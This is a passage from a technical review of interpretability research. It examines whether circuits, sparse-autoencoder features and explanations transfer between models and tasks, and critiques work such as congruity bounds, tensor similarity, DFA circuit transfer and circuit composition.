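This should mean that models with sufficiently different representations can't have equivalent interpretations, which is what one needs to treat a low score as evidence of different algorithms. But the bound is empty. Lemma G.3, in the paper's own appendix, proves under the same assumptions that

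d_repr ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

The numerator is therefore never positive, so the lower bound on ε is zero or negative, and any distance satisfies it. For example, if δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.1 and Δ is 0.05, d_repr is at most 0.25, and the bound subtracts 0.25 from it, which leaves a numerator of at most zero.

The proof of the lemma shows why this happens. By definition, a representation here must be linearly convertible into the model's output and back, with an error below δ. One can therefore convert model 1's hidden states into its output, treat that as model 2's output, and convert it into model 2's hidden states. The errors add up to at most δ₁ + Δ + δ₂. This conversion depends only on the models having similar outputs, so it works equally well for models with different algorithms.

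The definition also creates a dilemma. If the δs are small, the hidden states contain little beyond what the output already reveals, which leaves no room for the intermediate steps that distinguish one algorithm from another, but large δs make the bounds loose. The lemma also makes the upper bound less informative, because it implies that d_repr is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. Finding that two representations are identical can therefore at best halve the part of the bound that consists of d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

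A third result concerns the congruity procedure itself. Let R₁ and R₁* be the representations of two variants of model 1, and R₂ that of a variant of model 2. The result puts a lower limit on p₁:

p₁ ≥ 1 − inf over ε > 0 of ( P[d(R₁, R₁*) > κ₁ + ε] + P[d(R₁, R₂) < d_interp − ε] )

The idea is that model 1's variants will usually be the closer pair unless they are unusually far apart or a variant of model 2 happens to be close to them. The result can't be correct as printed, because ε can be made large enough that both probabilities are zero and p₁ must be 1, even for two identical sets of variants, where p₁ should be about 0.5. The proof works only if κ₁ + ε ≤ d_interp − ε, so ε can be at most (d_interp − κ₁)/2. With that restriction the result holds, but it applies only when the distance between the two sets of implementations exceeds the diameter of the first.

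Apart from that case, the claim that a low score indicates different algorithms rests on the permutation and IOI experiments. The theory better supports inferring a shared interpretation from similar representations, provided that compression is low.

Sun and Toneva also calculate how many variants one needs to estimate compression. Imagine covering the set of implementations with C small regions, where a random variant lands in the least likely region with probability q. For 95% confidence that the estimate is accurate to within the width of a region, the number of variants should be at least

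m = (ln C + ln 20) / q

The formula gives 8 variants for two equally likely regions and 120 for twenty. The ten variants per model in the IOI test would be enough only if the implementations were very concentrated. The formula applies to compression, not to congruity, but it gives an idea of how much of a varied set ten samples could miss.

### Which components don't matter?

In the IOI test, Sun and Toneva knew which heads to leave alone because Merullo and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues had already published circuits containing the important ones. If every application needed a circuit first, congruity would save researchers from having to interpret the circuit but not from having to find it, and finding a minimal circuit is intractable in general.

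Sun and Toneva reply that the method needs only some individual components whose removal leaves the behaviour unchanged, not a minimal circuit. They say existing scoring methods, such as activation patching and a faster approximation called attribution patching, can find these components in time that doesn't grow with the number of components. That is realistic for attribution patching, which uses gradients to score all components together, but ordinary activation patching tests them one by one.

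The faster method, attribution patching, is less reliable. Gupta and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on 16 of their models, whose circuits are known. A basic version of attribution patching that scores connections did poorly. ACDC, a slower method that tests connections in turn, did well, and so did a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points. A researcher who relied on the basic version could alter components that matter.

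Backup heads are a further difficulty, because components that are unimportant individually can be important together. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. A test that removes one component at a time could therefore mark both the name movers and their backups as unimportant. Altering all of them at once might break the behaviour, and the altered model would then no longer implement the same interpretation.

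Checking that each variant still does the task would catch this mistake, but not a subtler one. Suppose we leave the name movers intact and disable only the backup heads. The variant does the task just as well, but it responds differently to further interventions, because nothing now replaces the name movers if they fail. Causal abstraction takes these responses into account, so whether the variant has the same interpretation depends on whether the interpretation includes the backup mechanism. Someone who hasn't interpreted the model won't know that they need to decide whether to include it.

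The permutation experiment does not show how backup components affect the score, because its training method discourages them. The method penalises a network whenever swapping a matched component's activation fails to change the output as the program predicts, and a backup that compensated for the swap would incur this penalty. GPT-2 small has such backups. A test on networks with deliberately built-in backups would measure their effect.

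### Comparing representations or weights directly

A simpler approach is to skip the variants and measure how similar two models' representations are. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. For each model, CKA calculates how similar the representations of every pair of inputs are, then compares the two tables of similarities. The score is 1 if the tables match, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't affect it.

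CKA does not require fitting a linear map, but its score has no natural reference point. A value of 0.8 might be high or low for two networks that run the same algorithm. Congruity's variants provide a reference point because one can measure how much representations differ between implementations of the same interpretation. The two approaches could also be combined, since Sun and Toneva say that a kernel-based measure could replace their linear one.

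Both methods have the limitation that they compare models only on a chosen set of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure called tensor similarity that uses only the weights. It requires a special kind of network, in which layers multiply values together instead of applying the usual non-linear functions. A basic layer of this kind computes

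D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A network built from such layers is one large polynomial in its inputs, even if it has many layers. Different weights can give the same polynomial, for instance after swapping L and R, so comparing the weights directly would be misleading. Tensor similarity first removes these differences and then calculates a cosine similarity between the polynomials' coefficients. The result lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive scaling factor. The version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use gives the same result as comparing the two networks' outputs over all possible inputs drawn from a normal distribution, but without having to run them.

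Tensor similarity was tested on networks that read house numbers. In one experiment, the digit 9 was added to and removed from the training data. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with and without the 9, while CKA gave a much weaker signal. But the experiment applied CKA to the networks' outputs, so it doesn't show how well CKA would do on hidden representations.

In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor by training a network to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The network did so for 96% of the images with a diamond and still scored 81% on clean test images. For several measures, they calculated how much more similar two snapshots of the network were when both came from before the change, or both from after it, than when one came from before and the other from after.

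| Measure | Gap in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only if the tester already knew about the diamond. This matters for reuse because two models that match on every test sentence may still differ on inputs nobody thought to try, and congruity would miss the difference too.

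In its current form, tensor similarity can't replace congruity. It doesn't apply to GPT-2, Pythia or most other current models, because their non-linear functions rule out the algebra it relies on. The largest network in the paper is a two-layer transformer, and all the experiments compare snapshots from a single training run, not separately trained models. Because the measure covers all inputs, it would also give a low score to two models that do IOI in the same way but differ on everything else.

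More fundamentally, tensor similarity compares functions, and different algorithms can compute the same function. One network might calculate x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, and another by multiplying x + y by x − y. Their tensor similarity is 1 because the polynomial is the same. To distinguish them, one would have to apply the measure to matching parts of the two networks, such as individual paths from input to output, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name as the next step.

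## Can a finding be carried from one model to another?

Even if two models share an interpretation, editing or monitoring the target model still requires finding the parts that implement it. Researchers have tried to predict the target's circuit from the source's, translate individual directions from one model's activations to the other's, and tie a simple network to a large one during training. Any of these can work to some extent even if the two models run different algorithms, so a successful transfer is not in itself evidence of a shared mechanism.

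### Predicting the target model's circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues set out one such method in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA) starts with a list of importance scores for a task, one for each attention head and MLP in the source model, and converts it into a list for the target model:

target scores = source scores × W

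Each entry of the matrix W sets how much the importance of one source component adds to the predicted importance of one target component. Llama-3 1B has 528 components and Llama-3 3B has 700, so W has about 370,000 entries for this pair. DFA learns them without knowing the target's circuit in advance, by repeating four steps:

1. Score the source model's components on a task, using a version of attribution patching.
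2. Multiply the scores by W and squash each result into a value m between 0 and 1.
3. Run the target model on a corrupted prompt, which has the same structure but different task information. Replace each component's activation with m × (its activation on the original prompt) + (1 − m) × (its activation in the corrupted run).
4. Compare the target's output probabilities with those on the original prompt, and adjust W to bring them closer.

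If W gives high values of m to the right components, the model recovers its original answer even though the rest of it is working from the corrupted prompt. Setting every m to 1 would also achieve this, so the training signal includes a penalty on the average m:

loss = KL(original output ‖ output in step 3) + λ × average m

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

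Shao and colleagues used six tasks: IOI, a multiple-choice task, addition, subtraction, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. In the zero-shot setting, they trained W on all but one task, then fed in the source model's scores for the remaining task. This setting is the most informative because when W is trained and tested on the same task, its many entries can encode which target components matter with little information from the source scores.

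They scored each predicted circuit by keeping a growing share of the target model's components, in order of predicted importance, and measuring the area under the resulting faithfulness curve. An untrained W scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can do better than the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The table gives averages over the tasks, with direct attribution on the target model for comparison. The Qwen-2.5 averages leave out addition.

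| Source → target | Direct attribution | DFA, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.45 | 0.21 |

Shao and colleagues report that transfer works best from Llama-3 1B to 3B and gets weaker as the gap in size grows. But DFA's own score is about the same for the 3B target (0.44) as for the 8B target (0.46). Transfer looks weaker at 8B because direct attribution, the method DFA is compared with, does much better there. On the 3B model, direct attribution barely worked for three of the six tasks, scoring 0.28 on IOI, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction. DFA's biggest wins were on two of these tasks, addition (0.51) and subtraction (0.49). Direct attribution was better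 on both sets of science questions. With Qwen-2.5, DFA fails, scoring only slightly above an untrained W. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's components may be organised differently or that their importance scores may be noisier, but they did not test either explanation.

Shao and colleagues also suggest why a transferred circuit can beat one found directly: attribution may give cleaner results on small models, which DFA can then pass on to the target model. Their Llama-3 results don't fit this explanation well, because direct attribution improved with size, averaging 0.31 on the 1B model, 0.38 on the 3B model and 0.73 on the 8B model (although the paper labels the method for the 1B figure slightly differently). Another possible reason is that DFA repeatedly intervenes on the target model and checks the output, while attribution relies on gradient estimates. When they instead trained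 W to reproduce the target's attribution scores, the zero-shot average fell from 0.44 to 0.31.

The source scores contribute to the result, since shuffling them before applying the trained W lowered its score from 0.48 to 0.27 on multiple choice and from 0.51 to 0.34 on addition, though only from 0.31 to 0.28 on IOI. Matching components by relative depth, with no training, did no better than an untrained W. These controls don't rule out that W has learned a general list of useful components. Some components matter for almost every task, so the source scores for a new task probably resemble those for the training tasks, and shuffling destroys that resemblance. Feeding in the unshuffled scores of a different task would be a better control, but Shao and colleagues don't report one.

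A more flexible map makes the problem worse. Replacing W with a small non-linear network raised the average to 0.50 when the map was trained and tested on the same task, but lowered the zero-shot average to 0.32. Sutter and colleagues found something similar for causal abstraction, where a powerful alignment map fitted the names it was trained on but failed on new ones.

DFA's result for GPT-2 shows that a failed transfer isn't evidence of different mechanisms. On IOI, direct attribution scored 1.42 on GPT-2 medium, while DFA scored 0.25 zero-shot and 0.22 when trained on IOI itself. Yet Merullo and colleagues had found the smaller model's IOI circuit in the larger one by hand. A successful transfer is also limited evidence of shared mechanisms, because DFA predicts which components matter but not what they do. Its mapping is usable, but someone would still have to check whether, for example,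 the heads it picks for IOI include name movers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A list of components is a coarse finding. Researchers would also like to carry over finer ones, such as the direction in activation space that stands for a particular concept. The most common tool for finding many such directions at once is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and an SAE tries to break a layer's activations into parts that each have one meaning. It is a small network with two stages:

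f = σ(x W_e + b_e)  
x̂ = f W_d + b_d

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, often with tens of thousands of entries. The function σ sets most of them to zero; in a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest. The decoder then rebuilds x from the few features that remain, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

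Each feature has its own direction, a row of W_d, and x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. To find out what a feature means, a researcher or another language model reads passages in which it is active and writes a description, such as "adverbs that express frequency". Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and each SAE has thousands of features to label, so it would help if researchers could reuse an existing SAE on a new model.

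### Translating directions with a linear map

Two models of different widths have activation vectors of different lengths, so a direction from one has to be translated before it can be used in the other. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) does this with two learned maps, one from the small model to the large one and one back. Each map multiplies a residual stream vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The maps are trained on ordinary text so that the translated vectors match the other model's real ones, with an added penalty when mapping a vector to the large model and back doesn't return the original.

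A basic test is to run the first layers of one model, translate the result, and run the later layers of the other model on it. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Start in small, finish in large | Start in large, finish in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
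| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the combined models as close to the originals and limited by the weaker of the two. This fits GPT-2 small feeding into GPT-2 medium, which does about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but the other combinations do worse than the small model alone. Starting in Gemma-2 2B and finishing in 9B adds 0.76 to the 2B model's loss, so the right token typically gets less than half the probability that the 2B model gives it. Chen and colleagues also translated vectors from the small models to the larger ones and back, and the small models lost less than 1%. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, since almost any map into a larger space can be undone.

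The same maps can move a whole SAE. To use a small model's SAE on the large model, one translates the large model's activations down, applies the SAE, and translates the reconstruction back up. Because the translations are linear apart from a constant, these steps combine into a single SAE for the large model, with encoder P_down W_e and decoder W_d P_up. Without further training, this SAE performs poorly. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 in Gemma-2 2B to 0.42 in 9B, partly because the transferred SAE can only detect and write features in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model. It is still a useful starting point for training. In Pythia, further training from the transferred SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to learn the maps.

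Chen and colleagues also transferred probes and steering vectors between models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the text from a model's activations. On average across eight datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70M were about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia-160M as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. This shows that both models represent the same information linearly, but not that either model uses it.

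Steering is a stronger test because it changes behaviour. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push it towards some kind of output. Chen and colleagues computed one for each of several European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. They translated the vectors between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, reset their strength using data from the receiving model, and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. On average, the transferred vectors made the model answer in the intended language, but the languages fell into two groups. The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the model's own in one group and hardly at all in the other, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

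Chen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Oozeer and colleagues, that also used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes. Those studies covered steering with two possible outcomes and safety applications.

Some features also transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues used a language model to change the content of sentences while keeping their structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. For GPT-2 small and medium, they compared each feature's estimated effect on the next token before and after transfer. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest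 that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, studying a small model can't help explain the concepts that distinguish a larger one.

A direction's role can also change when it transfers. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a feature that turns off a later attention head by making the head attend to the start of the text, where it has little effect. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still turned off one head, but it also turned on another, which they could not explain. Successful steering is therefore evidence that two models represent something in a similar way and that some later part of the target model responds to it as intended, but not that the later steps are the same. All the model pairs in the study came from a single family with a shared tokenizer, so the results don't show whether a linear map would work between families.

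### Reusing an autoencoder after fine-tuning

If the target is a fine-tuned version of the source, the vectors have the same length and the directions may not need translating. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of a base model and of the chat model made from it. They then replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

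For Mistral-7B, the chat model's loss was 1.70 with its own activations, 1.78 with reconstructions from its own SAE, and 1.80 with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. The base SAE explained less of the variance (61% against 69%) and needed more active features per token, but this hardly affected the model's predictions. Transfer worked less well in the other direction, where the chat SAE added 0.28 to the base model's loss, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE. Results for Qwen1.5-0.5B were similar.

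Transfer failed in two ways. First, the SAEs poorly reconstructed very large activations from the other model. These activations made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks, but the errors spread through later layers, so Kissane and colleagues excluded these activations from the main tests. Second, SAEs didn't transfer at all between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differed by an unusually large amount. This suggests checking how much fine-tuning has changed the weights before reusing an SAE.

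Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem of large activations in Mistral-7B by training the base model's SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. Training an SAE from scratch took 800 million. The updated SAE was about as accurate and used fewer features per token. They did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret, or whether each still meant the same thing. The results show that one set of directions can describe both models' activations, as one would expect if fine-tuning changes little in that layer. They don't show what the models do with those directions, and a chat model that refuses requests its base model would answer must differ from it somewhere.

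### Same model, different features

Transferring features is a sensible way to transfer a finding only if the features belong to the source model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training several SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

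In Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared between two SAEs with about 33,000 features each. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% were. Adding more SAEs slowly increased the share of features with a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had descriptions that accurately predicted when they were active, so they weren't all noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't list the features that the model truly uses. Older SAE designs, which penalise the total size of the feature activations instead of keeping the top k, agreed more often.

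This makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. If separately trained SAEs for two models share 40% of their features, the models could still be identical, because two SAEs trained on the same model may agree no more often. Starting one SAE from another can instead make the models look more alike than they are. Chen and colleagues found that features stay closer to their initial directions when training starts from a transferred SAE than when it starts from random weights, so a feature found in both models may be there partly because it was copied.

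Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE. The average was about 75%, and most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

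The unstable features didn't recur individually, but the region of activation space they covered as a group did. Different SAEs seem to divide this region along different axes. This suggests transferring the features that have recurred across several SAEs, and treating the others as a group rather than labeling each one.

Similar directions may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes a test that removes a feature's contribution in one SAE, applies the same edit to its match in another, and compares the effects on the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Studies that transfer features between models could report this share alongside cosine similarity.

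### Building the simple network into the large one

Researchers can insert a known mechanism into a model instead of looking for it in a finished one. In 2024, Quirke and colleagues inserted verified circuits for addition into a larger network. A general way to do this is to copy a small network's weights into the first layers of a larger one and set the output weights of any new heads and neurons in those layers to zero. The new parts then add nothing to the residual stream at first, so the copied part computes exactly what it did before.

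At that point the two networks share a mechanism by construction, which a learned mapping can't guarantee. But the guarantee ends when training resumes. The new parts begin to contribute, the copied weights can change unless frozen, and later layers may develop another circuit instead of using the copied one. Researchers would have to test whether the trained network still depends on the copied circuit. They also can't use this approach to explain a model that someone else has already trained.

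### Bridges from sparse models to dense ones

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model to be easy to understand and then linked it to an existing one. In a weight-sparse transformer, nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

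One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It needs only 12 nodes (such as neurons and attention channels) and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

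To connect such a model to a dense one, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. Three signals guide the training:

- the sparse model's ordinary loss at predicting the next token
- the error when the bridges translate one model's activations into the other's
- the difference between the dense model's output and that of a hybrid run, which starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other

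They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write one, though the effect was weaker.

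Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and say only that they are consistent with having edited the dense model's own representation of the quotation mark or the line. Each test changes a single signal, so it doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses that signal through the same steps as the sparse model. The hybrid runs also reward bridges for producing the right output in the dense model, so we should expect some success even if the two models work differently inside. A stronger test would change each part of the sparse circuit in turn and check whether the dense model responds as the circuit predicts.

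There is also doubt about whether the circuits correctly describe the sparse models they come from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't reflect what the sparse models compute. If that is right, even a perfect bridge to another model would transfer a wrong explanation. Gao and colleagues say that fixing activations at their averages is an imperfect test and that a stricter one is needed.

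One alternative is to derive the sparse model from the dense one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small with products of sparse matrices, then fine-tunes the nonzero values. The converted model predicted text about as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start with a similar number of active weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), using under 1% as many training tokens. On IOI, removing the circuit found in the converted model hurt performance, while removing the one found in the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, which means that circuit wasn't necessary for the task. Starting from GPT-2's own weights gives a more direct reason to expect a shared mechanism than a trained bridge does, but fine-tuning could still have changed the mechanism.

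Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in sparse and dense models without using a bridge. They trained versions of one transformer to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, and compared a dense version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Their ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The overlap in heads is therefore weak evidence for a shared circuit. Since separately trained models can place the same function in different components, the low overlap in connections isn't strong evidence against one either.

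The best evidence that a sparse model's mechanism also exists in dense models comes from a prediction that needed no bridge. Gao and colleagues studied how a sparse model closes a list with either one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than a single bracket gives in 10. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A different algorithm could also get worse as lists get longer, so the shared mistake doesn't prove that dense models average brackets too. But no bridge or learned map was trained to produce this match, so it is harder to dismiss than a successful transfer.

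## Can the explanation of a simple task stand in for that of a harder one?

A reduction can carry a finding from one model to another on the same task, or it can stay within one model and use the explanation of an easy task to account for a harder one.

Such a reduction works only if the model does the harder task, or a stated part of it, using the mechanism that researchers already understand. Researchers must also be able to say what the rest of the task consists of and how it connects to the part they understand. The reduction of multiplication to squaring meets both conditions because its formula includes every remaining step. If researchers don't describe the rest, a claim such as "the model uses its copying heads here" can be true but explain very little.

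### From indirect objects to coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues made the most detailed attempt of this kind, comparing IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. Each prompt in the second task starts with a solved example to show that the answer should be a colour. It then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

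They traced the circuit for this task with the same path patching they had used for IOI, and found a similar sequence of steps.

| Step | IOI | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the repeated name | Mostly the same heads find the object that the question repeats |
| Choose what to copy | Inhibition heads tell the mover heads which name to ignore | Content-gatherer heads tell the mover heads which object the question is about |
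| Copy it | Mover heads copy the other name | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour |
| Lower a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers the repeated name | The same head is nearly inactive |

To test what the content gatherers do, Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the relevant words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

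The two circuits together contain 32 distinct heads, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the coloured objects circuit.

Whether the tasks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Both fit the description "find a repetition, use it to choose, copy the choice", but in IOI the model uses the repetition to determine what to avoid, and in the coloured-objects task it uses it to determine what to look for. The explanation of IOI can therefore stand in for the beginning and end of the coloured-objects task, but the content gatherers need their own explanation. That explanation is still incomplete, because it identifies the heads that pass on "pencil" but is less specific about how this leads the mover heads to the word before "pencil" in the list.

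### Repairing the weaker circuit

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether they had understood the difference between the circuits. In the coloured-objects task, the inhibition heads are active but unhelpful. They attend to all three colours and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. The negative mover gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is idle. If these four heads do the same job in both tasks, making them attend to the wrong colours should help the model.

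The researchers forced each of the four heads to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change caused no new mistakes. However, the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the logit of any token it attends to, so making it attend to two wrong colours will raise accuracy regardless of what the rest of the circuit does.

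The effect of the inhibition heads on later heads is more informative. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads the researchers had not altered, those that originally influenced the output most also tended to gain the most (rank correlation of 0.69). The researchers predicted this pattern from the IOI circuit, and it held for prompts with different grammar and different kinds of words.

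This is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads works in the same way on both kinds of prompt, but only when researchers supply the signal. When GPT-2 medium does the coloured-objects task unaided, the inhibition heads don't help, so an explanation copied unchanged from IOI would be wrong about the middle of the computation. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model works out which object the question is about too late for these heads to use it. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

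### How unusual is the overlap?

An overlap of 78% means little unless we know how much two unrelated tasks would share. Merullo and colleagues therefore analysed two more tasks in GPT-2 medium: completing a later year and naming a country's capital. They report that the IOI circuit contains 17% of the components for the year task, and the coloured-objects circuit contains 22%. For the capitals task, each circuit contains 25%.

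These percentages exaggerate the contrast. At least half of the components in the two new circuits are MLPs, which the analyses of IOI and coloured objects left out, so they could never count as shared. Counting only heads is fairer. Of the 28 heads for coloured objects, 25 also appear in the IOI circuit. Four of the seven heads for capitals, and three or four of the nine for years, also appear in the IOI and coloured-objects circuits. The two original tasks are still the most alike, but naming capitals uses many of the same mover heads, even though the answer isn't in the prompt.

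Merullo and colleagues say they picked the coloured objects task because they had noticed that the strategy for it resembled the one for IOI. Their result therefore shows that a large overlap is possible, but not that it is typical.

The two tasks share fewer heads in larger models. The researchers listed the ten heads with the most direct influence on the output in each task. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 Large, and none were in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved as mover or negative mover heads on both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so two tasks can use the same kinds of head without using the same ones. Counting shared heads is therefore a poor way to test a reduction in larger models, where researchers most want one.

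### Combining circuits for string edits

If a harder task consists of simpler ones, one might build its circuit by combining theirs. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a transformer with 58 million parameters they had trained on ten operations that edit a string of symbols. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce the full model's output when every other neuron was held at its average value. They then tested each of these circuits on the other operations.

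| Circuit | What the operation does | Accuracy on its own task | Accuracy on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Copies the string and doubles its last symbol | 93% | 83% |
| Repeat | Writes the string twice | 86% | 90% |
| Swap | Exchanges the first and last symbols | 94% | 65% |
| Shift | Moves the first symbol to the end | 95% | 16% |
| Reverse | Reverses the string | 96% | 0% |

The circuits for repeating and echoing can therefore copy a string, but the circuit for copying scored 0% on both repeating and echoing. Mondorf and colleagues note that one could in theory repeat a string by copying it twice. Evidently the copying circuit lacks whatever makes the model start again at the end of the string. An explanation of a simple task may thus describe a mechanism that the harder task also uses, but omit the part that makes that task harder.

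Some of the asymmetry may come from the method. When Mondorf and colleagues tested a circuit on another task, they kept the removed neurons at their average values from the circuit's own task. Every prompt used to find the copying circuit contains an instruction to copy, so those averages may preserve that instruction even when the prompt being tested contains "repeat" instead.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by set operations such as union, which keeps every neuron that belongs to either circuit. They report that such combinations account for the model's behaviour on tasks beyond the scope of the original circuits. This is encouraging, but a union is always at least as large as its parts, and the union of enough circuits would be the whole model, so a convincing case would require comparing the combined circuits with others of the same size. A union also doesn't show the order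 in which its neurons act, so someone would still have to explain how the parts work together. The training data may also have encouraged a modular solution, because each prompt, unlike ordinary text, names the operations to apply, and many prompts chain several of them.

### Parts of speech and next-token prediction

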